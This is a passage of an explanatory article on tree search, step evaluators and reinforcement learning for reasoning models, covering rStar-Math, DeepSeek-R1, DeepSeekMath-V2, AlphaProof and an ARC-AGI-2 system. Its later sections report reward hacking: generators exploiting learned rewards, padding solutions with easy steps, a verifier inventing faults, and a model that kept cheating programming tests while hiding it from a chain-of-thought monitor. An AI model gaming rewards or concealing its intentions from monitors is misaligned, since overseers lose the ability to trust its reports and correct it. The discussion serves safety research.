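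TS-LLM's results at answer time also varied by task. At about 500 generated tokens per problem, the best tree search on GSM8K scored 52.5%, and a score-weighted vote over independent solutions scored 52.3%. On the Game of 24, where both methods used about 680 tokens per problem, search solved 71.3% and the vote solved 50.6%. In chess endgames, search won 96.9% of games, compared with 73.8% for picking the best of several independent samples with a similar amount of computation. In both tasks where search did clearly better, one bad early move can make success impossible.

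### Four rounds of rStar-Math

In *rStar-Math*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran the cycle four times at Microsoft on 747,000 mathematics problems with known answers. The generator and the step evaluator each had 7 billion parameters. Each step consists of a line of reasoning, written as a comment, and Python code that carries it out. The system runs all the code on the path so far and drops any step whose code fails, but a step with a wrong formula can pass this check if its code runs.

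The search samples eight versions of each step and runs 16 rollouts per problem. A finished path scores +1 if its answer is right and −1 if it is wrong, and the system adds that score to every step on the path. Guan and colleagues considered the totals good enough to separate strong steps from weak ones but too noisy to use as exact targets. They therefore trained the evaluator on pairs. For each point in a solution, they took the two highest-valued next steps that led to right answers and the two lowest-valued that led to wrong ones, and minimized

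$$-\log\sigma\big(r_{\text{good}}-r_{\text{bad}}\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The loss is 0.13 if the evaluator scores the good step 2 points above the bad one, and 2.13 if it scores the good step 2 points below. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so the evaluator doesn't have to learn whether a step is worth 0.6 or 0.7.

In the first round, a 236-billion-parameter DeepSeek model ran the search because the 7-billion-parameter models weren't yet good enough to produce the data. This took about two weeks on 80 H100 GPUs. The small generator took over in the second round, and the step evaluator began guiding the search in the third. In every round, the researchers started again from the original base model and fine-tuned the generator on the two correct paths per problem with the highest average step values.

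| Round | Training problems solved | Generator alone, MATH-500 | With search, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 58.8% | – |
| 1 | 60.2% | 69.6% | 75.2% |
| 2 | 66.6% | 73.6% | 86.6% |
| 3 | 77.9% | 75.8% | 87.0% |
| 4 | 90.3% | 78.4% | 89.4% |

The large jump in search accuracy came in round 2, with the first evaluator trained on 16 rollouts per problem instead of eight. The generator improved most in round 1, when it was learning from a model over 30 times its size. By round 3 it scored slightly higher than that model's 75.3%. The number of solved training problems rose in round 4 in large part because the researchers gave unsolved problems 64 more rollouts and then up to 128.

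Guan and colleagues fine-tuned the same base model on three sets of correct solutions to isolate the value of searched training data. The model scored 72.4% on MATH-500 after training on random samples from the round-3 generator, 73.4% after training on the best of 32 samples as ranked by an outcome reward model, and 78.4% after training on searched paths. This is better evidence for search in training than the TS-LLM result, although the search also used more computation. Some of its advantage may come from solving harder problems rather than writing better steps.

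rStar-Math's main result is a rise in accuracy on MATH-500 from 58.8% to 90.0%. Training accounts for 19.6 points of the rise, and search over 64 paths for the other 11.6. The starting figure is low because it is the accuracy of the base model. Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of the same model scored 82.6% with one answer, and 88.4% when a 72-billion-parameter outcome reward model chose among eight. With eight searched paths, rStar-Math scored 89.4%, which is five more problems out of 500. Its lead was larger on AIME 2024, where it solved 15 of the 30 problems and Alibaba's model with the reward model solved eight.

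That comparison favors search because it matches methods by the number of finished solutions, not the number of generated tokens. Each searched path took an average of 5,453 generated tokens on MATH and 15,693 on AIME, including discarded steps.

Search with the same evaluator narrowed the gap between very different generators. On MATH, three generators with 3.8, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters scored 68.0%, 74.8% and 78.4% alone, and 85.4%, 87.8% and 89.4% with search. Guan and colleagues conclude that the evaluator sets the upper limit on performance once the generator is reasonably strong. The scores may also be close because few MATH problems were left to solve. On AIME, where all three systems had more room to improve, their scores ranged from 40.0% to 50.0%.

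### Why DeepSeek gave up on search in training

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe trying both process reward models and Monte Carlo tree search while developing their reasoning model, and abandoning both. The method they kept is much simpler. For each question, the generator writes 16 independent answers. A program gives each one a reward for a correct final answer and for following the required format. Training then makes an answer more or less likely according to its advantage,

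$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}.$$

If four of the 16 answers are right and the reward depends only on correctness, each right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. This calculation uses no learned evaluator and does not score individual steps.

They had three objections to process reward models:

- In general reasoning, it is hard to say where one step ends and the next begins.
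- Judging whether an intermediate step is correct is hard. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labels don't scale.
- Once a model supplies the reward, the generator learns to exploit it. Retraining the reward model takes more computation and complicates the whole process.

Their tree search had different problems. They prompted the model to tag its reasoning steps, searched over those steps using a trained value model, and then retrained both models on the results. Because text has far more possible continuations than a chess position, they capped the number of extensions at each node, which could leave the search stuck on mediocre solutions. The search relied on the value model at every step, and they found it hard to train one accurate enough for repeated rounds of search and retraining to keep improving the models.

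Guo and colleagues describe failed attempts at methods that were not their main focus, and they give no accuracy figures or detailed settings. They say the failures don't show that the methods can't work. They also found process reward models good at re-ranking finished answers and useful in guided search, but the benefits during large-scale reinforcement learning were small relative to the added computation.

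The account can be reconciled with rStar-Math, which uses code to mark off the steps, limits each path to 16 of them, and trains its generator only on paths with correct answers. An error by the step evaluator can change which correct path the generator copies, but it can't add a path with a wrong answer to the training data. In reinforcement learning on step scores, the evaluator's output is the reward, so the generator can learn to exploit any error in it.

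One base model, Qwen2-Math-7B, allows a rough comparison of the two approaches. It solved 22.3% of AIME 2024 problems after DeepSeek's reinforcement learning and 16.7% after fine-tuning on rStar-Math's searched paths, a difference of less than two problems out of 30. Adding search at answer time raised the rStar-Math model's score to 43.3%. The third option, if a stronger reasoning model is available, is to fine-tune on its outputs. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's outputs solved 55.5% with a single answer per problem, slightly more than the best rStar-Math system did with 64 searched paths.

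### Backtracking inside one chain

DeepSeek-R1's training produced something that looks like search. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version trained by reinforcement learning alone, began to check its work, abandon approaches and start again within a single chain of thought, without having been given examples of this. A chain that corrects its own mistake reaches a right answer more often than one that carries on, so training on final answers makes all of its text more likely, including the "wait" before the correction. The use of "wait" rose suddenly at one point in training. Throughout training, the chains grew longer, and accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

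Such a chain resembles a depth-first search written out as text. Failed attempts stay in the context, so the model can use what it learned from them, whereas the separate branches of an external tree search normally don't share information. The model also adjusts the amount of work to the difficulty of the problem. On 2024 competition problems, R1 used fewer than 7,000 tokens for the easy ones and more than 18,000 for the hardest.

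Sampling many answers from a model that doesn't reason this way is a poor substitute. On those competition problems, R1 solved 61.8% with an average of 8,793 thinking tokens, while GPT-4o solved 24.7% with 711 tokens. A majority vote over 16 GPT-4o answers barely helped, even though they totaled about 11,400 tokens, more than R1 used. On AIME 2024, a vote over 64 answers raised GPT-4o's score only from 9.3% to 13.4%.

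A long chain can still go wrong early and never recover, and a fresh attempt may avoid the error. R1 solved 79.8% of AIME 2024 problems with one chain and 86.7% with a majority vote. At least one of 64 chains was correct on 90.0% of the problems, so voting achieved about two-thirds of the gain possible with perfect selection. Guo and colleagues therefore describe voting and tree search as complements to long reasoning, but their evidence covers only voting because they report no tree search over R1's chains.

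A chain of reasoning also has no separate evaluator. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found that a generator asked to write and assess a proof in the same response tended to call it correct, even when a separately trained verifier easily found the flaws. Backtracking therefore lets a model return to an earlier point, as tree search does, but the model still judges its own reasoning.

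### Proof search with a checker

Most of DeepSeek's objections are much weaker when a proof assistant checks the work. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, searches for proofs in Lean. Each step is a Lean command, and Lean shows exactly what remains to be proved after it. Lean also checks the finished proof, so the value function is trained on reliable results. In 2024, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), after people had translated them into Lean. For the hardest problems, the system kept training during the competition on variants of the problem it was trying to solve, and some solutions took up to three days.

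AlphaProof succeeded even though the space of possible steps is enormous, as it is in ordinary text. This suggests that unreliable evaluation was a more serious problem for DeepSeek than the size of the search space, although DeepMind also used far more computation per problem than most users could.

### Proof search with a trained verifier

DeepSeekMath-V2 writes proofs in ordinary language, so no program can check them. Shao and colleagues trained a verifier to list a proof's faults and then give the proof a score $s'$ of 1 if it is complete, 0.5 if it has minor errors, or 0 if it has a fatal flaw. Mathematicians had scored sample proofs on the same scale, and the verifier's reward was $1-|s'-s|$, where $s$ is the mathematician's score.

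Under that reward, a verifier could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score of 0, even if it had invented the faults it listed. So the researchers trained a second model, a meta-verifier, to judge whether the listed faults were real and justified the score, and multiplied the reward by its rating. The average quality of the critiques, as rated by the meta-verifier itself, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before.

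They then trained the generator to write a proof followed by an honest review of it. Leaving aside a check on format, its reward was

$$0.76\,R_{\text{proof}}+0.24\,R_{\text{accuracy}}R_{\text{critique}},$$

where $R_{\text{proof}}$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $R_{\text{accuracy}}$ measures how close the generator's own score came to it, and $R_{\text{critique}}$ is the rating of its self-review. A worthless proof presented as perfect earns 0. The same proof with an accurate account of what is wrong earns 0.24, and a perfect proof recognized as such earns 1. The generator therefore gains by admitting a flaw, and gains more by fixing it.

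For the hardest problems, the system searches over whole proofs, so each edge of the tree is a rewrite:

1. Write 64 proofs and 64 reviews of each one.
2. Keep the 64 proofs with the highest average scores.
3. Pair each with eight of its reviews, preferring those that found faults, and write a revised proof from each pair.
4. Return to step 2, for up to 16 rounds, and stop early if a proof passes all 64 reviews.

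The first round takes 4,096 reviews, and each later round adds 512 new proofs. Human experts graded the final selections. The system fully solved five of the six problems from IMO 2025. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, and the best human score was 90.

The 64 reviews help only with flaws that the verifier sometimes detects. If each review independently has a 10% chance of detecting a particular flaw, all 64 will miss it about once in 850 cases. Shao and colleagues report that the proofs of fully solved problems passed every review, and that the generator typically identified the real flaws in its unsuccessful proofs. These results are encouraging, but they come from 24 competition problems.

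### Sampling in parallel, in public and in private

Johan Land, an independent researcher, built a system that needed no training. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes how it solves visual puzzles in which a few pairs of colored grids illustrate a hidden rule. Existing commercial models, chiefly GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, produce up to 29 independent candidate solutions, some by reasoning in text, some by reasoning from images and some by writing code. If the early candidates largely agree, the system skips the more expensive ones.

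Three judges then each read all the candidates' reasoning in one long prompt and name a first and a second choice, worth two points and one point. The system submits the two answers with the most points, since the benchmark allows two attempts. Land argues that reading the full reasoning lets a judge find a correct answer that only a minority of candidates reached, which a majority vote would discard. On the public test set, judging solved seven more cases than a majority vote and made up 13% of the total cost.

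On the benchmark's non-public tasks, the system scored 72.9% in early February 2026, at $38.99 per task. The two best single models scored 54.2% and 54.0%. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think beat the system's score within days. The system's lead over single models comes mostly from making many varied attempts, not from the judges alone. In at least one public task, all 29 candidates were wrong. Land also found that candidates became more alike and results got worse when models revised their answers repeatedly or followed a prescribed procedure. DeepSeekMath-V2 improved a good deal through revision, but its revisions responded to specific faults found by a trained verifier.

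Google has not published enough about Deep Think to classify it as tree search or best-of-n. The company says that the system explores several solutions in parallel and combines them before answering, and an earlier version solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems. But Google has not disclosed how many paths the system follows, whether a separate evaluator scores them, or whether the system prunes unfinished ones.

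OpenAI said in 2024 that it had trained o1, the first widely known reasoning model, by reinforcement learning to use a long chain of thought. Many researchers inferred that o1 used tree search or a process reward model. R1 reached similar results without either, which weakens that inference but doesn't show how OpenAI built o1.

### How an evaluator's errors get into the weights

Training a generator on outputs selected by an evaluator can make the flaws that the evaluator misses more common with each round. Suppose 20% of the generator's outputs are sound, 1% contain a subtle flaw that the evaluator always misses, and the rest are obviously wrong. The evaluator accepts 80% of the sound outputs, all of the subtly flawed ones and none of the others. Subtly flawed outputs then make up 5.9% of the accepted outputs, compared with 1% of everything the generator produced.

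If the generator learns to reproduce exactly what the evaluator accepted, 5.9% of its next outputs will be flawed too. The evaluator again accepts all of these but only 80% of the sound ones. Each round therefore multiplies the ratio of flawed to sound outputs by 1/0.8, or 1.25.

| Rounds of training | Flawed share of outputs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 6% |
| 5 | 13% |
| 10 | 32% |
| 20 | 81% |

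The evaluator's acceptance rate meanwhile rises from 17% to 96% over 20 rounds, so the training curve looks excellent. Real training is less extreme because developers add new problems, retrain evaluators and limit how much the generator can change. The direction of drift depends on whether the evaluator accepts flawed outputs more readily than sound ones. A final-answer check accepts flawed reasoning that happens to reach the correct answer as readily as sound reasoning, so training does not change the ratio of one to the other.

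Retraining the evaluator breaks the pattern only if the new labels come from a more reliable source. In the last two rounds of training DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier, Shao and colleagues replaced human labels with automatic ones. The system reviewed each proof many times, used meta-verification to check any reported faults, and labeled the proof correct if no fault was confirmed. If every review misses a flaw, the proof is labeled correct and trains the next verifier to accept that flaw. The researchers report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgment, which limits how common such cases can have been.

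Answer keys can introduce errors too. When Guan and colleagues examined 20 of the problems that rStar-Math still couldn't solve after four rounds, 19 had wrong answers in the key. On a problem like this, a search counts as successful only if it reaches the key's wrong answer, which becomes more likely with more searching. If the generator gives that answer on 2% of independent paths, the chance of reaching it at least once is 28% in 16 attempts and 92% in 128. Guan and colleagues tried to limit this by removing synthetic problems on which fewer than half of the paths agreed with the key.

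DeepSeek handled unreliable rewards mainly by limiting their use. For general requests, where no program can judge the answer, Guo and colleagues trained against learned reward models only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because they had found that longer training on those rewards could lead to reward hacking.

### Should training score the reasoning?

Researchers who care about safety disagree about whether a model's reasoning should count towards its reward. Lightman and colleagues argued in 2023 that it should, because rewarding each step directly encourages reasoning that people have approved and should make the reasoning easier to follow. Shao and colleagues add that, in practice, models trained on final answers still often write invalid proofs and tend to accept other invalid proofs as sound. Nobody knows the answer to an open problem, so graders can check only the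 reasoning.

The case against rewarding reasoning steps is that it can make the chain of thought less useful for monitoring. If a model isn't trained on how its chain of thought looks, a monitor reading it may see that the model is about to cheat. Rewarding good-looking steps trains the model to write them whether or not they describe how it reached the answer. One trivial way to do this is to pad a solution with easy lines, which raises its average step score. The verifier that earned full marks for invented faults is a small example of the same problem, because it produced convincing text that was part of what the reward required.

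In the 2025 paper *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, OpenAI researchers trained a model on programming tasks where it could cheat the tests, and penalized it when a second model detected an intention to cheat in its chain of thought. A little of this training reduced cheating, but with more, the model kept cheating and stopped mentioning it. As of September 2026, OpenAI's practice is not to show chains of thought to the automated graders it uses in reinforcement learning.

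The experiment penalized stated intentions and didn't reward valid mathematics, so it doesn't settle every case. A model can skip the tests without writing "I will skip the tests" in its chain of thought, but it is much harder to write a valid proof without including the key idea. Scoring submitted work also seems less risky than scoring private reasoning. DeepSeekMath-V2's reward covers the submitted proof and the attached review, which a mathematician would want to check anyway. Land's judges do read the reasoning, but the models aren't trained to satisfy them.

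Guo and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1 with some rewards that depended on its reasoning and one that did not. The reward model for helpfulness scored only the final summary, because they wanted to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. The reward model for safety scored the reasoning as well, to catch harmful content there. A third reward measured the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the intended language. It made the reasoning easier for people to read but slightly less accurate.
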